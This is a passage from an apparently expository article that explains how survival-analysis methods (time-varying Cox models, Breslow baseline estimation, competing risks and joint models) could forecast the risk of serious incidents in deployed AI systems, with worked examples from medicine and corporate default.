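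Austin (2012), in *Generating survival times to simulate Cox proportional hazards models with time-varying covariates*, works through this case for scores that grow in proportion to time, such as the total dose of a worker exposed to the same amount of radiation each day. The resulting event times follow what statisticians call a Gompertz distribution, in which the hazard grows exponentially. Dividing the second cumulative hazard by the first gives the factor by which the shortcut understates it:

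[exp(bgw) − 1] / (bgw)

Today's hazard and the baseline have both cancelled out, so an analyst who doesn't know the overall level of risk can still calculate how much a frozen score would distort the cumulative hazard, given b, the growth rate g and the window. For System B, b × g = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 per month.

| Window | System A | System B, score held at 3 | System B, score rising | Factor for B |
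|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.11 |
| 3 months | 4.3% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 1.37 |
| 6 months | 8.5% | 5.2% | 9.9% | 1.93 |
| 12 months | 16.3% | 10.2% | 36.2% | 4.18 |

At six months, the shortcut gives B a 5.2 percent chance of an incident instead of 9.9 percent and ranks the two systems in the wrong order. Over a year, the factor of 4.18 applies to the cumulative hazard, so the ratio between the probabilities is a little smaller, at about 3.5.

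When bgw is small, the factor is close to 1 + bgw/2. The shortcut understates the cumulative hazard by a factor of less than 1.1 as long as bgw stays below about 0.19, which means the hazard grows by no more than about a fifth during the window. B reaches that limit after 28 days. If its score rose by 0.04 points a month instead of 0.4, it would take more than nine months to reach the limit, and a six-month forecast could safely ignore the growth. The longest acceptable window therefore depends on b and g, and is about a quarter of the hazard's doubling time, which is 3.5 months for B.

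Using the score expected halfway through the window gives a better approximation and is no harder to calculate. B's score should reach 4.2 after three months, and holding it at that value for the full six months gives a risk of 9.3 percent.

Freezing a falling score has the opposite effect and overstates the risk. If B's score fell by 0.4 points a month, its six-month risk would be 3.1 percent, but the frozen score would give 5.2 percent. Freezing a score during a bad spell also overstates the risk if the score tends to return to a usual level afterwards. Duffie and colleagues found that firms' distance to default behaves like this. They estimated a separate usual level for each firm, because assuming the same level for all of them made firms that had consistently kept their debts low appear to face dramatically rising default risk in later years.

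Steady growth over the whole window is an assumption. *Generating Survival Times Using Cox Proportional Hazards Models with Cyclic and Piecewise* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses other paths to simulate two trials of an antibody against HIV. Participants were to receive an infusion every eight weeks. A participant's simulated hazard of infection rises as the antibody level falls, stops rising once too little remains to protect them, and drops back at the next infusion. The cumulative hazard still has an exact formula because each stretch of the path either rises steadily or stays constant.

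Their formulas also apply to System B. If its score rises for three months and then stays at 4.2, perhaps because its developer stops updating it, the six-month risk is 8.2 percent, just below A's. If the developer instead issues a fix every two months that returns the score to 3, and the score climbs by 0.4 a month in between, the risk is 6.4 percent. All these paths start at a score of 3 with the same upward slope, so a forecaster who knows only today's score and its recent trend cannot tell which path a system will follow.

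The shortcut works worst for scores that change only when the event is close. Therneau, Crowson and Atkinson imagine a variable recording that someone has called the family for a final visit, which would have an enormous hazard ratio for death. It would be almost useless for a forecast six months ahead, because nearly everyone who will die in that period still has a value of zero today. They routinely rerun their analyses with key scores delayed by one or two weeks, and they question the value of a score that predicts death within a week but not further ahead. An AI developer's decision to call an emergency safety review might behave the same way, and in that case a large b would be evidence that the decision is a useful alarm, but not that it is useful for a six-month forecast.

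### Why an average path is not enough

So far B's future score has been certain. Suppose instead that B's developer is equally likely to leave the model alone, so that the score stays at 3, or to develop it quickly, so that the score rises by 0.8 points a month. The risk is 5.2 percent on the flat path and 20.1 percent on the steep one, so the correct forecast is their average, 12.7 percent. The average path still rises by 0.4 points a month, and putting that path into the formula would give only 9.9 percent, as before.

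Two opposing effects account for the difference. The larger one here comes from the exponential in Cox's model. Gaining a point multiplies the hazard by 1.65 and losing a point divides it by 1.65, so a gain raises the hazard by more than an equal loss lowers it. The cumulative hazards on the two paths are 0.054 and 0.225, which average 0.139, while the cumulative hazard on the average path is 0.104. If this were the only effect, the forecast would be 1 − exp(−0.139), or 13.0 percent.

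The smaller effect comes from converting cumulative hazard into probability. A system can have its first incident only once, so each equal addition to H raises the probability by less than the one before. The steep path has about 4.2 times the cumulative hazard of the flat one but only 3.8 times the probability. The conversion effect lowers the forecast from 13.0 to 12.7 percent. Both effects are cases of Jensen's inequality, which holds that the average of a curved function differs from the function of the average. The hazard curves upward as the score rises, and the probability flattens as H rises.

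Which effect is larger depends on how likely the event is. With a baseline of 0.02 a month, ten times as high as before, the average path gives 64.6 percent and the correct forecast is 65.5 percent, so the two effects nearly cancel. With a baseline of 0.04, the average path gives 87.5 percent, which is higher than the correct forecast of 82.4 percent. If the uncertainty is slight and shifts the whole path up or down by the same amount, the effects balance at a cumulative hazard of one, which is a probability of 63 percent. Forecasts of serious AI incidents will mostly be well below that, so an analyst who ignores uncertainty about future scores will tend to understate the risk.

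The error also depends on how uncertain the slope is. If B's slope were either 0.3 or 0.5, the forecast would be 10.0 percent, hardly different from 9.9. The error grows roughly with the square of the spread between the two slopes, so a quarter of the spread gives about a sixteenth of the error. A single best-guess path is therefore adequate when the plausible paths are close together.

Fluctuation within the window affects the risk differently from uncertainty that lasts for the whole window. Suppose B's true score is 2 or 4 each month, at random, with an average of 3. The upward curve of the hazard still raises the six-month risk, from 5.2 to 5.9 percent. The flattening of the probability has almost no effect, because high and low scores tend to offset each other and most paths end with similar cumulative hazards. This applies only if the underlying capability changes, because noise in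 the evaluation doesn't change the hazard.

In most real cases there are too many paths to list, and Zheng and Heagerty point out that the averaging then requires numerical integration. A common alternative is to simulate thousands of paths from a model of the score, calculate 1 − exp(−H) for each, and average the results. The order matters because averaging the scores first and calculating one probability from that average gives the 9.9 percent answer.

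Ranking the two systems by six-month probability puts B first, at 12.7 percent to A's 8.5 percent, even though B has an even chance of taking the flat path, on which its risk is only 5.2 percent. A regulator with time to inspect only one system should probably choose B. But if the regulator can wait a month, they could evaluate B again and learn which path it has taken, since its score would then be either 3 or 3.8.

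With an internal score, the analyst must also avoid estimating the mix of possible paths from only the systems still in service. If many systems like B were split evenly between the flat and steep paths, 95 percent of those on the flat path and 80 percent of those on the steep path would have had no incident after six months. If an incident always led to withdrawal, the steep path would then account for only 46 percent of the systems still in service. An analyst who estimated the mix from those survivors would forecast 12.0 percent for the next system instead of the correct 12.7. With ten times the baseline, only 15 percent of the survivors would be on the steep path, and the forecast would be 49 percent instead of the correct 65.5.

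## What sets the overall level of risk

Suppose an evaluator knew in advance every score that Systems A and B will receive over the next six months. A stays at 4, and B climbs from 3 by 0.4 points a month. The accumulated relative hazards are then exactly 44.3 for A and 52.0 for B. To turn either number into a probability, the evaluator has to multiply it by the baseline hazard, and the scores contain no information about that.

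| Baseline hazard a month | System A, six months | System B, six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.002 | 8.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.02 | 58.8% | 64.6% |

B is riskier in every row because the baseline cancels when we compare the two systems. A regulator might accept both systems if the top row is right, but suspend both if the bottom row is right.

### Estimating the baseline from past incidents

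Cox regression estimates b without the baseline, so prediction needs a second step, as *Survival prediction models* explains. The usual method comes from the statistician Norman Breslow, who proposed it in the published discussion of Cox's 1972 paper. In the lottery comparison, each unit at risk holds exp(b × Z) tickets, and each incident is one draw. If the units hold 20 tickets between them when an incident happens, each ticket accounts for 1/20 of an incident. A unit with a score of zero holds exactly one ticket, so its cumulative hazard rises by 1/20. Xia, Ning and Huang (2018), in *Empirical Comparison of the Breslow Estimator and the Kalbfleisch Prentice Estimator*, give the formula for the cumulative baseline hazard:

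H0(t) = sum over incidents up to time t of 1 / [sum over units at risk of exp(b × Z)]

When scores change, each Z is the unit's score at the time of the incident. For models P, Q and R, the fitted b was 0.65. They had a total of 22.4 tickets at the month-2 incident and 17.1 at the month-5 incident, so the cumulative baseline after five months is 1/22.4 + 1/17.1, or 0.103. A model that scored 3 throughout would have had e^(0.65 × 3) = 7.03 tickets, which gives a cumulative hazard of 7.03 × 0.103 = 0.72 and a 52 percent chance of an incident within the five months.

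The baseline and b have to come from the same fit. If b were 0.5 instead of 0.65, the cumulative baseline would be about two-thirds higher, at 0.173, but the risk at a score of 3 would be almost the same, at 54 percent. The two differences nearly offset each other because 3 is within the range of scores in the data. Combining the baseline of 0.173 with a b of 0.65 would give a risk of 70 percent.

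The estimate rises only when an incident happens, so it stays flat after month 5 until observation ends at month 6. The flat stretch shows only that nobody had an incident in that time, and the danger may not have passed. The estimate doesn't extend beyond month 6, so a forecast for months 7 to 12 needs an assumption about the shape of the baseline, for example that it stays at its average so far. Wu and Chappell (2026), in *Estimating Baseline Survival Function in the Proportional Hazards Model Under Monotone Hazards*, assume that the baseline never falls, but their final value is still undefined if the longest observation ends without an event. In that case, they carry the previous value forward by convention.

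The estimate becomes less reliable even before it stops. In one of Xia and colleagues' simulations, with 50 units and scores from 0 to 10, the Breslow method overstated the survival of a unit with a score of zero by about 22 percentage points at the end of follow-up. For units scoring 5 or 10, the error was less than 5 points.

Medical researchers often take the level of risk from a different source than the hazard ratios. *Risk prediction for breast Cancer in Han Chinese women* takes relative risks from a study comparing patients with healthy women, and baseline hazards from cancer and death records in the city of Taixing. The comparison study could not supply the level of risk because its researchers chose how many patients to include. *A Breast Cancer Polygenic Risk Score Is Feasible for Risk Stratification* also combines hazard ratios for a genetic score with Norwegian incidence and mortality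 rates.

A registry's rate averages over people with many different scores, so the analyst must divide it by the average relative hazard to get the baseline. If AI models had an average of 0.01 serious incidents per model per month, and their average relative hazard was 5, the baseline would be 0.002 per model per month. The calculation requires a registry that records both incidents and the number of models in service.

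### The choice of clock

The baseline can vary with time, but "time" could mean the calendar date or the time since a model's release.

On a calendar clock, the baseline for a given month includes everything that affects all models in that month. If attackers everywhere acquire a better tool, every model's hazard rises by the same factor. The baseline includes this rise, so the models' ranking doesn't change. But a six-month forecast needs the baseline for future months, so the analyst must assume that its recent level or trend will continue. Suppose the baseline is now 0.002 a month and has been doubling every six months. The six-month risks are 8.5 percent for A and 9.9 percent for B if the baseline stops rising today, but 12.0 and 14.8 percent if the doubling continues.

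On a release clock, the baseline at month six is the hazard of a zero-score model six months after its launch. If analysts have followed earlier models for a year, they can use those data to estimate the baseline for the first year of a model released today. This assumes that models with the same score face the same hazard at the same age, whichever year they came out. If the attackers' new tool appeared in 2026, data from 2025 launches would give too low a baseline for a 2027 launch.

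The choice of clock can also change the estimate of b. *The choice of time scales in survival analysis has implications* (Vilsmeier, Büchele and colleagues, 2026) analyses data on 29,607 older patients with fractures in German hospitals that gained certification as specialist centres. On a calendar clock, patients admitted after certification appeared to die at 1.13 times the rate of those admitted before it, a statistically significant difference. When time was measured from admission, the ratio was 1.04 and not statistically significant.

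The calendar result was an artefact. The risk of death is highest in the first days after admission. Within each hospital, the patients from before certification were all admitted first, so on any date when both groups were under observation, they had usually already survived those days. When Vilsmeier and colleagues included both calendar time and time since admission in one model, the ratio was 1.00. Matching patients by admission date gave 0.99.

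The same artefact could arise with AI models. If incidents are most common soon after release, and newer models score higher on capability tests, a calendar clock would compare new, high-scoring models with older ones already past their riskiest months. The estimate of b would be too high. Including both release date and model age in one analysis can separate these effects, but a forecast for a new model still needs an assumption about how the effect of release date will continue.

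On either clock, a unit counts as at risk only while someone is observing it. *Analysis of follow-up data in large biobank cohorts* (Kolde, Koitmäe et al., 2025) gives the example of a person born in 1940 who joined a study in 2010 and died in 2015. On an age clock, this person should be in the risk sets only from age 70 to 75, because the study could not have recruited anyone who had died earlier. Similarly, if monitoring of a model began a year after its release, its first year should not count as twelve safe months. Models withdrawn during their first year never entered the data, so counting those months for the survivors would make the baseline too low.

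### When no incident has happened

If there have been no incidents, the Breslow estimate is zero throughout, which is not a usable forecast, but the record still puts an upper bound on the hazard. Suppose 20 similar systems have each been in service for ten months without a serious incident, for a total of 200 system-months. If the hazard is a constant h a month, the probability of seeing no incidents is exp(−200h). This falls to 5 percent when h is 3.0/200, or about 0.015, so the 95 percent upper bound is about 1.5 percent a month.

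This bound is too weak to rule out even the 8.5 percent forecast for System A, because it allows a risk of up to 8.6 percent for each system over six months. Lowering the six-month bound to 1 percent would take about 1,800 system-months without an incident, or 150 systems for a year.

The bound also applies only to systems like those in the record, so a clean record from weak models gives little reassurance about a much more capable one. If all the systems in the record scored 0, the bound is on the baseline. With b = 0.5, a system that scored 4 could then have a hazard of up to 0.11 a month, or a six-month risk of up to 49 percent. The value of b has to come from another source, because it can't be estimated from a record without incidents.

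The calculation also assumes that the systems fail independently and that somebody would have noticed any incident. If people notice only half of all incidents, the bound doubles to 3 percent a month. For events that have never happened, such as a loss of human control, forecasters usually rely on expert judgement for the base rate.

### Exposure

If a model handles N queries a month and r0 is the baseline hazard per query, its monthly hazard is

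h(t) = N(t) × r0(t) × exp(b × Z(t))

N cancels from the ranking only when every system has the same traffic, because it is then part of the shared baseline. If B had half of A's traffic and all else stayed the same, B's six-month risk would fall from 9.9 to 5.1 percent, below A's 8.5 percent.

Most safety benchmarks omit N. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79 percent rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates. It recommends multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, failed to refuse 2.2 percent of benchmark requests about self-harm and 4.9 percent of hateful or toxic ones. Hateful or toxic requests are also almost three times as common in a large collection of real conversations. The expected number of failures per 100,000 queries is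 therefore 1.1 for self-harm and 6.9 for hateful or toxic requests, a sixfold difference, compared with about a twofold difference on the benchmark.

Within one category, this correction multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, so it preserves their ranking, but differences in the number of users can change it. Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises. In conversations about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both responded inadequately 12.5 percent of the time. But the OpenAI model had an estimated 46,200 such conversations a month, compared with 2,300 for the Anthropic model. After weighting for severity and response quality, the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model. Google's gemini-3.6-flash had a lower failure rate, 9.7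 percent, but seven times the Anthropic model's burden. These are rough estimates of exposure, and Yu and colleagues stress that they are not counts of harmed teenagers.

They also use a benchmark score to estimate financial loss. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, extracted copyrighted material from GPT-4 Turbo in 0.6 percent of benchmark attempts. About 1 percent of real queries use known jailbreaks, about 0.2 percent of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit, and a medium-sized platform handles about 3.65 million queries a year. Multiplying these gives an expected 0.44 lawsuits a year. If lawsuits arrive independently, the chance of at least one in a year is about 35 percent.

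Only the 0.6 percent comes from the benchmark. The weakest input is the 1 percent, because most jailbreaks have nothing to do with copyright. If only a tenth of them do, the chance of a lawsuit falls to about 4 percent. Yu and colleagues present their calculation as an illustration of orders of magnitude, which is reasonable because an error in any input changes the cumulative hazard by the same factor.

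### What AI incident counts leave out

Public databases of AI incidents seem a natural source for a baseline. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) uses data from the OECD's AI incident monitor, which recorded about 20 events a month in 2018, more than 500 by late 2023 and a peak of 844 in early 2024. The paper's scenarios for 2030 range from below current levels to more than 2,500 events a month.

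*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that counts of reported AI incidents depend on the rate of harm per use, the amount of use and the chance that anyone reports an incident. They also depend on how each database defines an incident. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD monitor uses a separate category for events that could plausibly have led to harm.

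Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, compared growth in incidents with growth in usage. Their incident index, which combines news reports, lawsuits and company disclosures such as banned accounts, grew 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025, while their usage index grew 19-fold. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent. Because risk per query can fall while risk per month rises, a forecaster who uses risk per query must also forecast traffic. The fall persisted when Trout and colleagues removed any one data source, but they suspect that underreporting is growing, which would exaggerate the fall. They did not try to estimate an absolute incident rate, because the sources measure different things.

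Self-driving cars allow a rare check on media-based counts, because California requires companies to report collisions and miles driven. Abraham and colleagues found that monthly counts in the AI Incident Database correlated only weakly (0.12) with the mandatory collision reports. Database incidents per million miles appeared to fall between late 2020 and late 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant. Incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in the database, so the most recent months, which matter most for a near-term forecast, will tend to look safer than they were.

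If incidents are equally likely to be reported for every system, missing incidents lower the estimated baseline but don't change the estimate of b. Equal reporting is unlikely for AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Suppose journalists report 60 percent of incidents at models that score 4 and 30 percent at models that score 2. If the true b is 0.5, the hazard ratio between them is 2.7, but the reported incidents would give a ratio of 5.4 and an estimated b of 0.85.

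Some harms don't happen on a particular date, so a hazard model can't treat them as events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that dependency and subtle persuasion build up slowly and rarely produce something to report.

More detailed records do not solve the problem if they lack a count of systems in use. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of failures and vulnerabilities in AI agents. Among generative systems that acted on their own or with some supervision, actual harm occurred in 54 percent of the records for fully autonomous agents and 8 percent of those for assistants. These shares do not imply a hazard ratio of about seven, because many records describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated before anyone suffered harm, and the share of such records differs between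 the groups. Kumar and colleagues say that the registry cannot provide failure rates because it does not record how many agents ran without trouble.

### Withdrawal and other competing events

A competing event removes a unit before the event of interest can happen. For a deployed AI model, the main competing event is withdrawal by the developer. Analysts can usually treat withdrawn models as censored when they estimate b. But Kolde and colleagues warn that absolute risks need more care, because 1 − exp(−H) then gives the probability of an incident if nobody withdrew the model.

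If the incident hazard h and the withdrawal hazard c are both constant, the probability that an incident will actually happen within w months is

[h / (h + c)] × [1 − exp(−(h + c) × w)]

A higher score can therefore raise the hazard of an incident while lowering its probability. A model with an incident hazard of 0.01 a month and a withdrawal hazard of 0.02 a month has a 10.1 percent chance of an incident within a year. A second model scores one point higher, so its incident hazard is 1.65 times as large, but its developer is alarmed by the score and more likely to withdraw it, which raises the withdrawal hazard to 0.2. Its chance of an incident within a year is 7.1 percent. *Different competing risks models applied to data from the Australian Orthopaedic Association* describes the same effect for artificial joints, where a patient characteristic may raise the rate of repeat surgery without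 raising its probability, because some patients die first.

Whether to include withdrawal depends on the decision. An insurer covering the second model for a year would want the 7.1 percent risk, which accounts for possible withdrawal. A developer deciding whether to keep the model in service for the whole year should use the 18.0 percent risk without withdrawal.

These calculations hold the scores fixed. *Simulation shows undesirable results for competing risks analysis with time-dependent covariates* notes that when scores change, the probability of one event in the presence of others is not clearly defined. If the score ends at withdrawal as well as at an incident, the analyst has to model the score, the incidents and the withdrawals together.

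## Modelling the score and the event together

A product's evaluation scores end when the product does, but a forecast needs their future path. *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* (2020), a guide for medical researchers, describes two ways around this problem. The first predicts the event directly from today's information, without forecasting the score. The second uses a single model for both the score's path and the event. Medical statisticians developed the second approach for patients with a few noisy measurements each, and economists developed a version for companies, whose finances they can observe every month.

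### The joint model

A joint model consists of two linked sub-models. Rizopoulos, Murawska and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Predictions with Time-Dependent Covariates in Survival Analysis*, describe the usual form. The first sub-model describes the score:

reading at time t = m(t) + measurement error

m(t) = average path at time t + this patient's deviation from it

Here m(t) is the patient's true score, which nobody observes directly. The deviation depends on a few numbers for each patient, called random effects, such as how far above average the score started and how much faster than average it is rising. The model treats these numbers as draws from a bell-shaped distribution, whose spread it estimates from all the patients together.

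The second sub-model is a hazard that depends on the true score instead of the reading:

h(t) = h0(t) × exp(b × m(t))

The two sub-models share the random effects because these determine m(t). A patient whose true score rises quickly will tend to have high readings and an early event. The model assumes that nothing else connects the readings to the event, so if we knew a patient's random effects, we would learn nothing more from the readings about when the event will happen.

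The baseline h0(t) doesn't cancel here as it does in Cox's method. Davies and colleagues note that the analyst has to specify its form, often as a flexible curve. A fitted joint model therefore includes an estimate of the level of risk, but only for the period the data cover.

Using the true score corrects for measurement error. Suppose true scores vary between AI systems with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise in an evaluation has a standard deviation of 0.5. Only 80 percent of the variance in the readings comes from differences in true scores. If incidents are rare and b is 0.5, a hazard model fitted to the raw readings would estimate b at about 0.4. A joint model can separate noise from real differences because most systems have several readings, and the scatter of those readings around each system's own path shows how large the noise is.

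Fitting the sub-models together also deals with scores that stop at the event. Units with the steepest paths tend to have the event early, so they have the fewest readings. A path model fitted only to the readings would underestimate how fast scores rise, but in a joint model an early event counts as further evidence of a steep path. The random effects determine all of m(t), including its unobserved continuation after the event, so the usual survival formula is valid again, and the survival probability given the random effects is exp(−H).

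The timing of measurements can depend on earlier readings. Doctors ask patients to come back sooner after a bad result, and an AI developer might re-evaluate a model after an alarming score. Rizopoulos and colleagues explain that a joint model allows for this as long as the timing depends only on readings in the data. It would not account for a developer skipping an evaluation because its staff privately expect a bad score.

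### From readings to a probability

An invented example, System C, shows how a prediction works. Suppose that, in a joint model fitted to earlier systems, every system started with a true score of 1, half gained 0.2 points a month and half gained 0.5. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5, b is 0.5 and the baseline is 0.002 a month. System C has been in service for six months without an incident, and its readings in months 2, 4 and 6 were 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0.

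1. **Compare the readings with each path.** The slow path predicts readings of 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2, and the fast path predicts 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0. The actual readings are about twice as likely on the slow path, so its probability is 67.3 percent.
2. **Take survival into account.** A system on the slow path had a 97.3 percent chance of reaching month 6 without an incident, compared with 95.5 percent on the fast path. This raises the probability of the slow path to 67.7 percent. With ten times the baseline, it would be 71 percent.
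3. **Extend each path and add up the hazard.** Over the next six months, the slow path rises from 2.2 to 3.4 and has a cumulative hazard of 0.049. The fast path rises from 4.0 to 7.0 and has a cumulative hazard of 0.206. The probabilities of an incident are 4.8 and 18.6 percent.
4. **Average the probabilities.** With weights of 67.7 and 32.3 percent, the forecast is 9.3 percent.

Holding the score at its last reading of 3.0 would give a forecast of 5.2 percent. The forecast also changes with each new reading. If System C scored 2.5 next month, the slow path would be almost certain and the new six-month forecast would be 5.3 percent. If it scored 4.4, the forecast would be 23 percent.

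Real joint models have a continuous range of possible paths, so Rizopoulos and colleagues use simulation. They draw values for b, the baseline and the other parameters, to reflect uncertainty in their estimates. They then draw random effects for the new patient from the values that fit the patient's readings and survival so far. Each draw produces a path and a survival probability for the window, and the forecast is the average of these probabilities.

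One shortcut is to use only the most probable random effects, which for System C would mean the slow path and a forecast of 4.8 percent. Ferrer, Putter and Proust-Lima (2017), in *Individual dynamic predictions using landmarking and joint modelling*, tested this on simulated prostate cancer patients. Early in follow-up, when each patient had few measurements, the shortcut gave much worse probabilities than averaging did. It ranked patients about as well, so checking only the ranking would not have revealed the problem.

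### Medical applications

*Joint Modeling of Longitudinal Markers and Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Baart, van der Palen and colleagues, 2021) applies a joint model to 345 patients born with the two main arteries of the heart swapped. Surgeons correct this soon after birth, but the base of the new aorta can widen as the child grows, and its valve can start to leak. The data included 1,223 ultrasound measurements of the diameter of the aortic base, or three to four per patient. The event was a leak of at least a given severity, which 111 patients developed.

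Each extra millimetre of diameter multiplied the hazard by 1.04 (95 percent interval 0.99 to 1.09) in a Cox model with a changing score, and by 1.14 (1.08 to 1.21) in the joint model. For two patients whose diameters differ by 10 millimetres, these estimates imply hazard ratios of about 1.5 and 3.7.

Part of the difference probably comes from how Baart and colleagues filled the gaps between visits. In the Cox model, they applied each measurement to the period before it. When one child developed a leak, the model compared that child with others whose diameters were measured at later visits, after they had grown. This overstated the other children's diameters and understated the effect of diameter. Carrying measurements forward would have understated the other children's diameters instead. The joint model avoids both errors by estimating a smooth growth curve for each child.

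When Baart and colleagues added the aorta's growth rate to the joint model, each unit increase in that rate multiplied the hazard by 2.28, and the diameter remained significant. They then produced forecasts for two girls who had similar predicted risks after one measurement. With later measurements, the predicted risk fell for the girl whose aorta stopped widening and became high for the girl whose aorta kept growing.

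Ferrer and colleagues report a similar pair of patients treated with radiotherapy for prostate cancer, whose data were not used to fit the model. About a year and a half after treatment, the patients had similar histories of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker for the disease. Over the next year, patient A's PSA rose sharply while patient B's continued to fall. The predicted probability of recurrence was then above 70 percent for A and below 11 percent for B. A's cancer returned three years after treatment, and B had no recurrence in 13 years of follow-up. The model ranked the two patients correctly, but two patients are too few to determine whether 70 percent was the right probability.

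Some medical decisions depend on a patient's absolute risk. Men with low-risk prostate cancer often have regular biopsies instead of immediate treatment, and doctors can use a joint model to judge when the next biopsy is worthwhile. In an example from *Personalized Decision Making for Biopsies in Prostate Cancer Active Surveillance Programs* (2019), the threshold for a biopsy is a 10 percent risk that the cancer has progressed. One patient's estimated risk was 7.8 percent at four years, so the recommendation was to wait. By 5.3 years the estimate had risen to 13.5 percent, and the recommendation changed to a biopsy.

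*Personalized Dynamic Prediction Model for Biopsy Timing in Patients With Prostate Cancer* estimates the effects of such thresholds. In the data used to develop its model, 82 percent of repeat biopsies found no worsening. A threshold of 7.5 percent at a year and a half after diagnosis would avoid a third of biopsies and delay the detection of a worsening cancer in 11 of every 1,000 patients. A threshold of 15 percent would avoid almost two-thirds but delay detection in 46 of every 1,000. If the model's probabilities were all twice as high as they should be, it would rank the patients correctly, but many would have unnecessary biopsies.

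### Forecasting corporate default

Duffie and colleagues also combine a model of scores with a model of events, but their unit is a company and the event is a default, such as a bankruptcy or a missed interest payment. They call the hazard the default intensity and measure it in expected defaults per year. Their estimate is:

default hazard = exp(−2.156 − 1.129 × D − 0.694 × R − 0.105 × r + 1.203 × S)

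D is the firm's distance to default, and R is its stock return over the past year. r is the three-month Treasury rate in percent, and S is the S&P 500's return over the past year. One extra point of distance to default cuts the hazard by about two-thirds. The positive coefficient on S seems odd, since it implies more defaults after a rise in the market. Duffie and colleagues suggest that the coefficient may be positive because individual firms' returns move with the market.

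In the formula, the constant and the two economic variables take the place of a separate baseline curve, because they have the same values for every firm at a given time.

The second part of the model forecasts the variables. It is autoregressive, which means that it predicts next month's values from this month's. Apart from a smaller term for interest rates, the equation for distance to default is:

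next month's D = D + 0.0355 × (target − D) + random shock

Each firm's distance to default has its own target, which reflects how much debt the firm tends to carry. On average, the distance closes 3.55 percent of the gap to the target each month, or half of it in about 19 months. The shocks have a standard deviation of 0.346. Similar equations describe interest rates and the stock market. Duffie and colleagues then average the probability of default over many simulated paths.

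Mergers have their own hazard, with the same form as the default hazard but different coefficients. A high stock return goes with a lower hazard of default and a higher hazard of merger. The simulation uses both hazards. *Personalized Biopsy Schedules Using an Interval‐Censored Cause‐Specific Joint Model* allows for competing events in patients in a similar way.

Duffie and colleagues can estimate the hazards and the autoregressive model separately because they assume that exits are "doubly stochastic". This means that once we know the paths of all the variables, each firm's default or merger is a matter of independent chance. The likelihood is then the product of two factors, one containing only the parameters of the paths and the other only those of the hazards, so maximising each factor separately maximises the product. The hazard estimates are the same as those from an ordinary model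 with changing scores and competing events.

The score and event parts of a medical joint model can't be fitted separately, because the hazard depends on a true score that nobody observes, and both the readings and the events contain information about it. Duffie and colleagues can fit the parts separately because they treat their monthly values as exact and hold them constant until the next month, which leaves no hidden score to estimate. An evaluator of AI systems with frequent, precise scores could also do this, but one with a few noisy scores per system would do better with a joint model.

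The fitted hazards sum to about 471 expected defaults over the 392,404 firm-months in the data, compared with the 497 that occurred. This is only weak evidence that the model gets the level of risk right, because fitting chooses the constant to bring the expected total close to the observed one. It does not show that the model would predict the right number of defaults in later years.

To test the model on new data, Duffie and colleagues estimated it from the years up to 1992 and used it to rank firms from 1993 onwards. The fifth of firms with the highest predicted one-year risk included about 92 percent of those that defaulted within the year. The accuracy ratio measures how well forecasts rank firms, and a random order scores about zero. It averaged 0.87 for one-year default forecasts and 0.70 for five-year ones. Moody's credit ratings scored 0.65 at one year, although over a shorter period.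 The merger forecasts were no better than a random order, with a score of −0.03.

Halving every firm's predicted probability of default would leave these ratios unchanged. All of the paper's tests on new data are of this kind, so they show that the model ranks firms well but not that its probabilities are right.

### Xerox and the shape of the hazard curve

By January 2001, Xerox's shares had lost 71 percent of their value in a year, and its distance to default was 0.95. With these figures, the formula gives a default hazard of about 4.6 percent a year. If the hazard stayed at that level, Xerox would have about a 17 percent chance of defaulting within four years.

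Duffie and colleagues estimated Xerox's target distance to default at 4.4, so their model predicts a recovery, with an expected distance of about 2.2 after one year and 3.0 after two. The forecast hazard is therefore high in the first months and much lower later if the firm survives them.

We can roughly calculate the slope from their published estimates if we ignore the interest-rate term and hold the other variables fixed. The hazard after one year is 1.2 percent a year along the expected path, but 2.2 percent when averaged over the random shocks, because the hazard curves upward. The four-year probability of default is about 6 percent, roughly a third of the figure from the frozen score.

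By January 2004 Xerox's distance to default had risen to 3.7, close to the 3.5 that the same calculation gives. This is weak evidence for the path model, because the data used for the estimates run to 2004 and so include the recovery.

### When the forecasts go wrong

A joint model's predictions depend on how accurately it describes the path of the score. Ferrer and colleagues simulated patients whose PSA fell after treatment and then rose, as it often does. With the correct path, the joint model was more accurate than models that predict the event directly from the score at the time of prediction. A slight error in the path, of a size that analysts usually accept, removed almost all of this advantage. When the joint model assumed a straight line, its predictions during the first five years were much worse than those of the direct models.

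AI scores could easily produce such errors. Accuracy on a benchmark cannot exceed 100 percent, so a straight line through a model's early results will eventually predict impossible scores. A deployed model's score may also stay flat for months and then jump when its developer releases an update. In *Landmarking 2.0*, Putter and van Houwelingen (2021) propose a compromise that uses a path model only to calculate the expected future score, then fits a Cox model to those values. This method still needs a reasonable forecast of the score.

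A joint model can also be wrong about how the hazard depends on the score's path. In another of Ferrer and colleagues' simulations, the hazard depended on both the level of PSA and its slope. Leaving out the slope more than tripled the squared error of the joint model's three-year predictions made one year after treatment. Adding more scores is not always a practical remedy. Davies and colleagues report that joint models can become difficult to fit with more than three or four scores.

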